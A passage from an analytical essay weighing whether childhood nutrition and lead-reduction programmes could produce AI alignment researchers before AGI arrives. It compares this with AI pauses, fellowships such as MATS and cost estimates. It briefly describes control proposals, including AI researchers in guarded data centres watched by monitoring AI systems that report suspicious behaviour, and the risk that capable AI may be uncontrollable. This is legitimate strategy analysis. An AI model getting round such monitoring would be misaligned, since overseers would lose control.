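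Childhood programmes take three to six times as long as that, and the allowance grows accordingly. Ord's forecast places roughly a third of the probability after 2050. A programme that produces its first researchers in the 2050s would therefore have to be at least three times as good as the quicker options, before any allowance for AI, to match them. The projects Ord recommends also tend to yield something along the way. A new organisation can do useful work in its third year, while children in a programme have to grow up before they can do research.

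Ord also argues that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which counts against late researchers because extra people make the most difference while a field is small. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people who work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If alignment grew by 10% a year, it would be about ten times its present size in 24 years. If one person's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, crowding alone would reduce the value of a researcher who starts 24 years late by nine tenths. Combined with a 5% hazard, this cuts their value from 0.29 of an early researcher's to 0.03. The field can't grow that fast indefinitely, and a larger field might have better ideas about what to work on, which would make each person more productive. Even so, it seems right that crowding makes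 late researchers less valuable.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives short timelines more weight and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. Even on the expert panel's forecast, that date is around 2044, when a child born in 2028 would be 16. Delaney adds that people should specialise, with today's secondary school pupils concentrating on longer timelines because they will be able to help if those prove right. This advice fits today's 16-year-olds much better than children who haven't been born.

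Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a research agenda left half-finished when AGI arrives can still be useful, because researchers could hand it to capable AI systems and direct them to continue. A childhood programme doesn't have this advantage. If the cut-off date comes when the child is 12, she will be too young to have done any alignment research, so the programme will have contributed nothing to alignment even though it has helped her a lot.

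### Very short timelines might be hopeless

Benson-Tilsen responds to the preference for quick work by arguing that such work might fail anyway. If AGI is five years away and alignment is very hard, there may be almost nothing anyone can do, so people should put more effort into the futures where they have a chance. *FAQ* borrows card players' advice to "play to your outs", where outs are the few cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one.

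An effort that will probably come too late can be worth more than one that will probably come in time, if its benefit is large enough. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI comes within five years and a 20% chance that it comes later. Effort aimed at the short timeline would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points if AGI comes within five years, and the same amount of effort aimed at the long timeline would lower it by 1 point if AGI comes later. Multiplying each benefit by its probability gives 0.08 points for the short timeline and 0.2 for the long one. The long-term effort is the better choice even though it is four times as likely to be wasted.

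Those numbers are invented, and people who have tried to estimate the real ones disagree with Benson-Tilsen. Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that experienced people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover probably have the most influence if the date is early, because the field is small and has close ties to the leading companies. Funders can do more if the date is nearer 2035, since it takes time to spend large sums well. Work on improving the future after people avoid a takeover matters most if automation comes later still.

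Forethought calls this a rough note, and the two researchers behind it are so unsure how valuable the future would be in each case that they say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. But a child born in 2028 would be 17 in the latest of their three scenarios. The argument that short timelines are hopeless supports moving some effort from 2027 to the 2030s or 2040s, but it gives no particular reason to prefer a method that takes 30 years to one that takes 10.

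It also depends on having a possible way to succeed. Strong amplification could be one, if Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment is a problem of insight that much more brilliant people could solve. But a gain of 3 IQ points is the sort of small, dependable improvement that *FAQ* warns against relying on in a desperate situation.

### A place in the portfolio

One argument for trying to produce researchers who may arrive too late is that hardly anyone is doing it. *FAQ* asks whether a reader would prefer to be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification. Benson-Tilsen thinks the imbalance is a collective mistake. Each donor or researcher asks which area is most important, reasonably answers that it is AI safety, and puts all their money or effort there. Nobody checks how the total is divided,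 so an area that deserves a small share gets almost nothing. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, similarly asks for work that would save humanity if AGI took 20 or 50 years, as well as work for the next 10.

A field's neglect can outweigh even a very large loss from delay. If a person's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, as assumed earlier, the third person in one field does 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th person in another field that is equally promising overall. At a 20% annual hazard, a 24-year delay divides the expected benefit by about 200, so the third person still contributes more in expectation. People who reject reprogenetics don't think the fields are equally promising, and being third is no advantage in a field that can't succeed. But the calculation shows that "AGI will come first" is not a sufficient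 objection without some estimate of the other factors.

Early-life interventions don't have the same advantage of being neglected, since governments have iodised salt for generations and spend vast amounts on schools. Few people support these programmes for the sake of alignment, but that doesn't make them neglected, because an extra dollar for schools has the same effect on children whatever the donor's motive. The best candidate for a neglected intervention is reducing lead poisoning in poorer countries, where modest sums could still do a lot.

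A donor whose portfolio has room for slow projects still has to choose among them. Childhood programmes would compete for that share with reprogenetics, which could bring far larger gains after a similar wait, and with efforts to teach and recruit teenagers, which take perhaps a third of the time. The donor could reasonably accept Benson-Tilsen's whole argument about portfolios and still give nothing to childhood programmes on alignment grounds.

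### Weakening the motive to build AGI

Weaker demand for AGI is the one benefit that would not have to wait for children to grow up. The usual public argument for building AGI is that it will bring abundance by curing diseases and speeding up science. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that more capable people could bring much of that abundance themselves. According to *FAQ*, a credible plan to reach abundance without AGI would make the risk of building it harder to justify.

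Because the effect could start early, it would not need to be large. Lowering the annual hazard from 5% to 4.9% for 30 years would raise the probability of surviving the whole period from 21.5% to 22.2%. That gain of 0.7 percentage points is about 20 times what the childhood programme in the earlier example achieved through research. It would also keep human researchers useful for slightly longer, including any who had benefited from better childhoods.

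It is much less clear whether the hazard would change at all. Benson-Tilsen expects the effect to be fairly small, since many people who build AI want money, power or status and would find another justification for building it. An investor who expects AGI by 2030 also has little reason to give it up for the discoveries of people who will start work in the 2050s, so the plan would mostly influence those who already expect a long wait.

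In the discussion below *FAQ*, one reader suggested that falling birth rates give countries a reason to want AGI, as a substitute for missing workers. The reader thought reprogenetics might weaken that reason by making parenthood less risky and so raising birth rates. Another reader thought that people with children would be more careful about risks to the future. Benson-Tilsen found both ideas plausible, but had heard that many senior researchers at the leading AI companies already have children.

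Better nutrition and less lead would also make parenthood less risky, but parents in the countries building AGI already take most of these improvements for granted. And a gain of a few IQ points is small compared with what AI companies promise.

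## Whether a pause on AI would give children time to grow up

Governments and AI companies could also delay the cut-off date by pausing AI development. The annual hazard would be close to zero while the pause held. With a hazard of 20% a year for the 30 years to 2057, human alignment research has about a 0.1% chance of still mattering by then. A fully effective pause for the first 20 of those years would raise the chance to 11%, and one for all 30 would raise it to nearly 100%.

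An early-life programme that begins in 2027 would produce its first useful research in 2048 if everything goes quickly, in 2057 for a more typical person, and in 2072 if both rollout and training are slow. A pause that started now would therefore have to last at least 20 years, and more like 30. Even then it would last only until the first results, and people usually need another five or ten years to produce a substantial amount of work.

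No pause, however long, would keep the children's work useful if it allowed AI to become as good as the best alignment researchers.

### A halt lasting decades

Of the proposed pauses, a draft treaty from MIRI comes closest to giving children the time they need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them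 in a monitored facility. Countries would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had years of success solving problems in their field, experts agreed on which methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

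A halt on these terms would keep human researchers useful, since it aims to stop AI before it can automate AI research. People could keep using existing systems, so an alignment researcher in 2057 might have AI help not much better than today's. A halt gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because once a company has trained a model that can automate AI research, inspectors have to control how people use that model as well as which new models companies train.

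Such a long halt is conceivable only because of the ban on research. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three every year. Ten more years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 59,000, and dangerous training would eventually be possible on ordinary computers. To limit the fall to a factor of 100 over 30 years, the ban would have to hold efficiency improvements to about 17% a year. That would be difficult, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could plausibly keep track of them.

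The AI Futures Project discusses a similar option, Plan S, alongside its main proposal. One participant in an online discussion took Plan S to mean a delay of more than 25 years. If such a delay began in 2027, a child born in 2028 would be at least 24 when it ended. A precocious researcher could have contributed by that age, but a typical one would not have.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Without a treaty, a pause would be far too short for children to grow up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

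Cooperation between the American and Chinese governments has barely started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wants to slow AI development down, but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Superintelligence in 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a shorter delay, called Plan A. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, when a child born in 2028 would be 12.

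Human research would lose most of its value even earlier. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed a small part of the scenario, explains that companies would keep improving AI until the mid-2030s and then pause at about the level of top human geniuses. Billions of these systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems watched them and reported anything suspicious to people. The child born in 2028 would be about seven when this began.

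In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. An indefinite pause would not help children much, because billions of AI researchers as able as the best people alive would already be working on alignment.

Kokotajlo relies on AI because he thinks a decade of research by humans alone would probably not be enough. A billion AI researchers that were really trying to help and thought 100 times as fast as people might finish in a few years. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble because early AGI systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be aligned or controllable. If they are right, people will have to do much more of the work themselves, and the case for a halt lasting decades is stronger.

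Plan A is also far from being policy. Its authors put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would be least likely to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining in detail how governments would monitor AI companies without giving a procedure for deciding how to respond.

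### Limits that AI companies propose

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

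Nobody can say how much time a pause would provide. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a version from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which each lab promises not to cross a limit until it reaches a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. A lab might reach that milestone in months or never.

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, so their limits would probably still let it replace human alignment researchers. If childhood programmes led to healthier children and more capable adults, OpenAI's principle would allow more powerful AI, which wouldn't gain time, although 3 IQ points would make almost no difference to the limit.

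The proposal is voluntary and needs the support of OpenAI's rivals. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers to work on shared measures. But he warns that Pachocki's main measure, based on how well a model predicts text, leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

Amodei's proposal includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively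 if it stayed in force throughout. These delays might be useful for safety, but they are very short compared with a childhood.

### What a pause is for

Benson-Tilsen considers a pause a top priority, but asks in *FAQ* what people would do with it. He expects a ban to stop some but not all research towards AGI, so the danger would eventually return. He compares a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which only helps for long if somebody also repairs the hull.

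As a remedy, Benson-Tilsen proposes making people much more intelligent, mainly through reprogenetics. If even a generation of much abler people could not solve alignment, he hopes they would find another way to avoid disaster, such as a stronger ban on AGI.

Yudkowsky would also delay AGI first and then make people smarter. When he said in 2023 that genetically modified children had no time to grow up, he was assuming that AI development would continue. If it halted for 30 or 40 years, that objection would mostly no longer apply, although methods for adults might still be quicker.

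One of the people behind *AI 2040* was less convinced. In an online discussion, a reader asked why Plan S did not include human intelligence enhancement, and argued that the extra decades should be used for exactly that. The *AI 2040* contributor replied that making people smarter is only one of several ways to prepare the world better, along with better public debate and reliable lie detectors, and that enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence and get there faster. The contributor added that raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations, as the reader had in mind, would take at least about 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly.

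Both sides were discussing enormous gains. Better nutrition and less lead exposure would be a poor reason to pause AI, but they could still be worth funding during a pause that governments had agreed to for other reasons.

### A faster solution or a longer pause

*FAQ* claims that if humanity has only one long-term way out, preparing for a pause well enough to find it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

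Extending a pause on AI by a year helps in exactly the same cases as finding the solution a year sooner. Let *S* be the date when the solution is ready and *T* the date when AGI arrives. The solution works only if *S* < *T*. Finding it a year sooner changes this condition to *S* − 1 < *T*, and extending the pause by a year changes it to *S* < *T* + 1, which is equivalent. For example, suppose the solution needs 40 years, a pause covers the first 10, and after that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The chance of success is 0.95³⁰, or 21.5%. Either change raises it to 0.95²⁹, or 22.6%.

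An extra year of pause is worth the same as getting reprogenetics a year sooner only if reprogenetics is the only approach that could work. If ordinary alignment research, better methods for adults and political reform could each succeed as well, the extra year of pause would be worth more, because it would give all of them more time.

It also assumes that a year of pause delays AGI by a year. Kokotajlo warns that companies could accumulate 10 or even 100 times as much computing power during a slowdown, so AI would advance faster if the deal collapsed. A one-year pause might then delay AGI by only a few months, and finding the solution a year sooner would be worth more. To prevent this, Plan A would require that data centres built after the deal be destroyed if the deal broke down.

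If biologists needed better AI to develop reprogenetics, a year-long pause on AI progress would also set back their work, and the pause would lose part of its benefit.

An early-life programme can save little time by starting sooner. Each year saved would give its beneficiaries an extra year of useful work, as an extra year of pause would. But rollout takes only 3 of the 30 years in the middle case and 10 of the 45 in the slow case, and money cannot make children grow up faster. Even an immediate rollout would therefore help these children's research no more than 3 to 10 extra years of pause. Reprogenetics has more time to save because some of its delay comes from laboratory work that funders could speed up.

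### Whether a pause could last long enough

Alexander expects a long pause to fail eventually. Two US-Russian nuclear arms treaties, START and New START, together lasted a few decades, but New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Either side of a pause could also hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of them, and that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Partly for these reasons, Plan A is designed to finish its work within a decade or two.

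A simple model shows what this means for children. Suppose a pause starts in 2027 and is fully effective until it collapses, with a constant chance *c* of collapsing each year. After the collapse, the annual hazard is *p*. The probability that human research still matters after *n* years is

(1 − *c*)ⁿ + *c*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *c*)ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / (*p* − *c*).

The first term is the chance that the pause is still in force, and the second is the chance that it has collapsed but the cut-off date has not yet come. The table uses a 20% hazard after the collapse.

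| Annual chance of collapse | Still matters in 2048 | In 2057 | In 2072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 59% | 44% |
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 13% |
| 10% | 19% | 8% | 2% |
| No pause | 0.9% | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |

If the pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would last 20 years on average, which is a good record for an agreement between rivals. Even then, a typical child who benefited from the programme would have only about a one in four chance of being ready before it ended.

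Governments could improve these odds by making AI development slow to restart. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that supply them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Ten years of extra warning would raise the figure for 2057 from 27% to 45%. The draft treaty doesn't go that far because it is meant to preserve safe uses of existing AI and remain politically acceptable.

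All of these figures also assume that the pause happens. If such a pause had a 5% chance of starting in 2027 and a 5% chance of collapsing each year afterwards, human research would have about a 1.5% chance of still mattering in 2057, and more than nine tenths of that chance would come from the pause. For people who expect AGI very soon, the value of childhood programmes for alignment therefore depends almost entirely on a long pause. It depends much less on a pause for someone who puts the hazard at 2% a year, since human research would then have a 55% chance of still mattering in 2057 without one.

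### Waiting without an end date

Waiting for smarter people has no clear end point, because nobody knows how much smarter they would have to be, and if the first generation failed, someone could always propose waiting for the next. A longer delay would also do more harm. Amodei predicts in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, would persist during the delay, which is one reason Alexander thinks it should last decades at most.

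Any pause that lasts until alignment is solved is open-ended, whoever solves it. A fixed end date would be easier to negotiate but dangerous if alignment was still unsolved by then, so MIRI's draft and Plan A both let governments extend the pause. Governments would need some evidence that the wait was achieving something. Reprogenetics could provide a little through laboratory progress, but a nutrition programme could not show any benefit to alignment until the late 2040s at the earliest.

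### Everyone else gets the time too

A pause long enough for children to grow up would also give everyone else more time. If 3,000 people worked on alignment throughout a 30-year pause, they would put in 90,000 person-years of work before a typical beneficiary of the programme produced anything. Some of the other children born in 2028 would also become alignment researchers, without the programme's help. Thirty years might also be enough to develop ways of making adults smarter, even if Benson-Tilsen is right that this would take decades.

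Benson-Tilsen thinks more time may not be enough. He compares solving alignment to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon, and doubts that people as they are now could do it even in 50 years. His doubt is a reason to prefer very large gains in intelligence to a programme that adds about 1% more researchers.

In the earlier example, where today's field would solve alignment by the end of 2066, such a programme brought the solution forward by 18 days. If the field needed until the end of 2100, the programme would have longer to take effect and would bring the solution forward by about four and a half months. If alignment research were the only way to make AI safe, that would be worth as much as extending a 70-year pause by the same amount.

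## Moving existing adults into alignment research

Premise 4 is that other uses of the same money and effort produce results in time. The most obvious candidate is talent redirection, which means moving capable adults into alignment research from other work or study. Childhood programmes are slow because the children must grow up and be trained, whereas a 27-year-old physicist is already an adult and has done most of the training. It is less clear whether funding redirection produces additional good researchers or mostly helps people who would have entered the field anyway.

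### Routes into the field

Fellowships are the best documented route. In autumn 2026 MATS offered ten weeks of mentored research, with $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing and meals. In a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said the median age of its fellows was 27. About 15% of fellows have a doctorate, and 20% don't yet have a first degree.

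Some programmes are for people further into their careers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for up to six months, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Organisations can also directly hire senior researchers from other fields.

Career advice costs much less. An adviser might spend a few hours with a software engineer who then changes field for the rest of her career. But the adviser can't get to know her in that time and has little influence over what she does next.

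Immigration could bring in people the field can't currently reach. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that America and China are pulling further ahead of other countries, both in training the best AI researchers and in attracting them from abroad. These findings cover AI in general, and a visa helps alignment only if its holder goes on to work on it. Visas would probably help most with able adults in poorer countries. A lack of money and contacts already holds these adults back, as it would later hold back children protected from lead exposure, and a visa could solve part of that problem within a year or two.

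The last route is to persuade people to stop building AI. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of deep learning, appealed to his former students and other researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and he wants people to join independent groups such as LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. He acknowledges that the information and resources available only to company staff are real reasons to stay.

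A resignation from an AI company doesn't necessarily add an alignment researcher. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and decided to leave the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes Joe Benton's move to METR, which gained a safety researcher that Anthropic lost. Benton may well do more good at METR, but the field only grows when someone who was doing other work starts on alignment.

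### How many people the field has and trains

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time staff in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. Alignment is only part of the technical work, which also includes security and tests for dangerous abilities in models.

These are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and are probably too low. The analysis lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought there were more than 40. Another noticed that the new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the true current number might also be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate. The number of technical staff has been growing by about 21% a year, which would mean roughly 750 by the end of 2026,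 or up to 1,500 if the second reader is right.

Far more people are training for this work than there are new posts. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time and is moving from two cohorts a year to three, which would bring it to about 360 fellows a year. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships of all kinds during the year. Growth of 21% adds only about 130 technical posts a year to a field of 600, or 250 to a field of 1,200. The real imbalance is smaller, because some people do two fellowships, return to university or replace staff who leave, but most fellows still can't be going straight into new posts.

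Those who do get in can publish research within a year. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 22 of the 30 respondents from the cohort that started early that year had already published, as had 12 of the 33 from the summer cohort.

In a fundraising post, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. About 80% of those who took part before 2025 were still working on AI safety, and 10% had founded a safety organisation or team.

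### How much of this the programmes cause

The 80% figure doesn't show how many alumni would have been working on AI safety anyway. MATS makes offers to about 120 of its 2,200 applicants and tends to choose people who already have research experience or references from safety organisations, so many of them could have found another way into the field. Successful alumni were also more likely to answer the survey, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its effect.

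When asked in the survey how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make the field more capable. But if the number of posts is limited, a stronger CV mostly affects who gets them. In an earlier MATS survey, 24% of alumni thought the programme had sped up a publication by at least a month. If they are right, that is a benefit, but a much smaller one than adding a researcher.

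New organisations are better evidence that MATS has made the field larger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, credits MATS with Apollo's existence, and Apollo had about 19 technical staff in 2025. Some would have worked on safety elsewhere, but Apollo probably created several posts that would not otherwise have existed.

MATS could get closer to a proper test by tracking the last applicants to receive offers and the first people on its waiting list. The two groups should be similar, so if far more of those who received offers were working on alignment three years later, the fellowship would probably be the reason. The summer 2026 waiting list had about 63 people, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

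### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who can work independently from the start, which makes it hard for newcomers to get the experience they need to become independent. Training more beginners doesn't solve this and may just increase the number of people looking for that experience.

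Plenty of people are willing to mentor. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post, Kidd reports that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. A later version of the post gives annual growth rates of 2.2-fold for mentor applications and 1.8-fold for applications from would-be fellows, but only 1.25-fold for the number of working researchers. Kidd proposes encouraging more people to found organisations and training programmes. One experienced researcher replied that founders must make hard judgements with little feedback, so an organisation without at least one experienced founder is likely to do badly.

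Supervision should get easier as today's juniors gain experience, but AI could overtake them first. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice badly designed AI-written code that juniors often accept. A 22-year-old who joins the field now may therefore have only a few years to develop judgement that is still worth paying for. Moving adults into the field also has a deadline, but it is much easier to meet than one that requires a child to grow up.

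### Finding the right people and keeping them

As a programme expands, it has to accept people further down its ranking, which should lower the average quality. The decline may be slow, because the rankings are unreliable. In an analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that everything in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped to predict who got in but hardly predicted the ratings, partly because nearly everyone admitted had done well on it, so their scores differed little. But if MATS can barely tell its 120th applicant from its 180th, then accepting both should lower the average quality only slightly, provided it can find mentors for them.

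People disagree about whether the quality of MATS fellows has already fallen. One critic who had assessed grants claimed that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this and said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently improved. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly, although the fourth had also included more very weak fellows. The 2026 analysis doesn't support either side very well, since average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth.

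The argument is partly about what counts as good work. Another critic praised MATS as impressively well run but believed it had dropped the mentors who worked on the real problem in favour of easier and less useful research. Mentors' ratings can't settle this, because a mentor with the wrong research agenda can still give high marks to a fellow who carries it out well.

Some recruits end up making AI more capable. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, that participant took a job at OpenAI making its models more capable, and still does that work. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm.

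This outcome seems fairly uncommon among people who complete fellowships. In a quick tally of more than 600 alumni of nine programmes, about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Many more work on the safety teams. Kidd counts them as a success, but Bengio thinks they should leave.

### Hiring eminent outsiders

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody can get great alignment work by paying acknowledged geniuses from other fields $5 million each, even though their independence makes them attractive hires if supervision is the bottleneck. He says they made their names in fields where it quickly becomes clear whether a result is good, and might not do as well where it doesn't. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. Yudkowsky thinks the alignment field can't either,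 so a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise.

He doesn't object to redirection itself. In the same essay he imagines a civilisation that survives AI, in which half the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead. He also concedes that highly talented people have a better chance than most, especially if they are in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. He sees a little more hope in promising large rewards that are given only after someone has done good work. Nobody would then need to predict who will succeed, although someone would still have to recognise good work.

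The best-known successes mostly fit this concession. Paul Christiano did prize-winning work on algorithms as a student, took up alignment young, and helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback that companies now use in their chatbots. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both entered the field very young, helped establish the study of what happens inside neural networks. All three seem to have come because the problem interested them, unlike a famous scientist who accepts a generous offer.

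Scott Aaronson is closer to the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Aaronson was already a leading quantum computing theorist when he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, and he stayed for two years. His best-known result there was a way to hide a statistical signal in a chatbot's text so that others can check whether AI wrote it. The method was clever and potentially useful, but it doesn't help make a more capable system pursue the right goals.

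Bengio's case is harder to judge. He admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he didn't want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He changed direction only after ChatGPT came out, and nobody had to pay him to do it. He has since proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to make honest predictions instead of pursuing goals of its own. 80,000 Hours reports that he now believes such a predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design is so sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work of his nonprofit, LawZero, so at least some governments are willing to fund an eminent newcomer.

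These cases can't refute Yudkowsky, who thinks hardly anyone can recognise real progress and so would not be impressed by the field's approval. But they suggest that interest in the problem matters more than fame, and that donors should be wary of trying to buy that interest. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to childhood programmes. If funders can't recognise good alignment work now, they might not recognise it in the 2050s either, when the children would be doing it, even if the programmes had raised the children's IQs by 3 points.

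### What $10 million would add

Suppose a donor wants to spend $10 million to produce additional alignment researchers, and can either fund MATS-style fellowships over the next two years or help prevent lead poisoning in poorer countries. Both estimates below exclude the researchers' later salaries.

| Step | Fellowships for adults | Preventing lead poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40,800 per fellow | $1 per IQ point |
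| People reached | 245 fellows | 3.3 million children, who gain 3 points each |
| Possible researchers | 196 who stay in the field (80%) | 470 more people with IQs above 145 |
| Additional researchers | 39 (one in five of those who stay) | 0.5 (one in 1,000 of those people) |
| Value after allowing for the delay | 39 | 0.14 |

The fellowship cost is Kidd's figure. For lead, $1 per IQ point is the forum commenter's unexplained estimate, which is so low that it probably favours the childhood programme. In the calculation, the children have an average IQ of 90 before the gain, and all of them keep the gain into adulthood. Those who go into alignment start useful research in about 2054, 24 years after the adults, so with a 5% annual hazard each is worth 0.29 of one of the adults. The share of high scorers who go into alignment is a guess, and so is the share of fellows who are additional, meaning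 that the field would not otherwise have had them or anyone as good in their place.

On these assumptions the fellowships add nearly 300 times as much. The next table changes some of the assumptions.

| Change | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 0.14 |
| One in 100 of the fellows who stay is additional | 2 | 0.14 |
| One in 100 of the high scorers enters alignment | 39 | 1.4 |
| The cut-off date never comes | 39 | 0.5 |
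| The annual hazard is 20% | 39 | 0.002 |
| The first three changes together | 2 | 4.7 |

Even if the cut-off date never came, fellowships would be about 80 times as good as improving childhood environments, because so few of the children would become alignment researchers. The children might be better at research than the average fellow, but each would have to be worth nearly 300 fellows to make up the difference.

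The comparison could be reversed if very few fellows add to the total number of researchers. The fellowships produce more researchers than improving childhood environments as long as more than about one fellow in 1,400 does so. If the number of posts is fixed and every fellow takes one from somebody equally good, the fellowships add nobody, and even the seventh of a researcher expected from the childhood spending would be better. This is unlikely to be literally true while alumni are founding organisations, which creates new posts. But the donor would be paying for a third more fellows than MATS plans to train over those two years, and without more supervisors the share who add to the total could easily fall well below one in five.

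If there are too few posts, the donor could pay salaries instead. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would employ 20 people for two years, or 40 person-years of work. The childhood programme's half a researcher would do about 9 person-years over a 20-year career. At a 5% hazard, we should expect 37 of the adults' person-years to come before the cut-off date, but only about 1.5 of the child's.

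Paying salaries only works if there are 20 good people to hire who would not otherwise be working on alignment. Hiring managers tell Kidd that they need people and already have the money to hire them, but that the applicants aren't good enough.

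## Raising the cognitive performance of adults

If alignment organisations have money but too few good applicants, a donor could try to make adults better at thinking, including the field's current researchers. This wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up, and the treatments could go directly to people who work on alignment, whereas hardly any of the children in a nutrition programme would ever enter the field. But current treatments have small effects, and treatments that might have large effects haven't been developed yet.

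### Cleaner air

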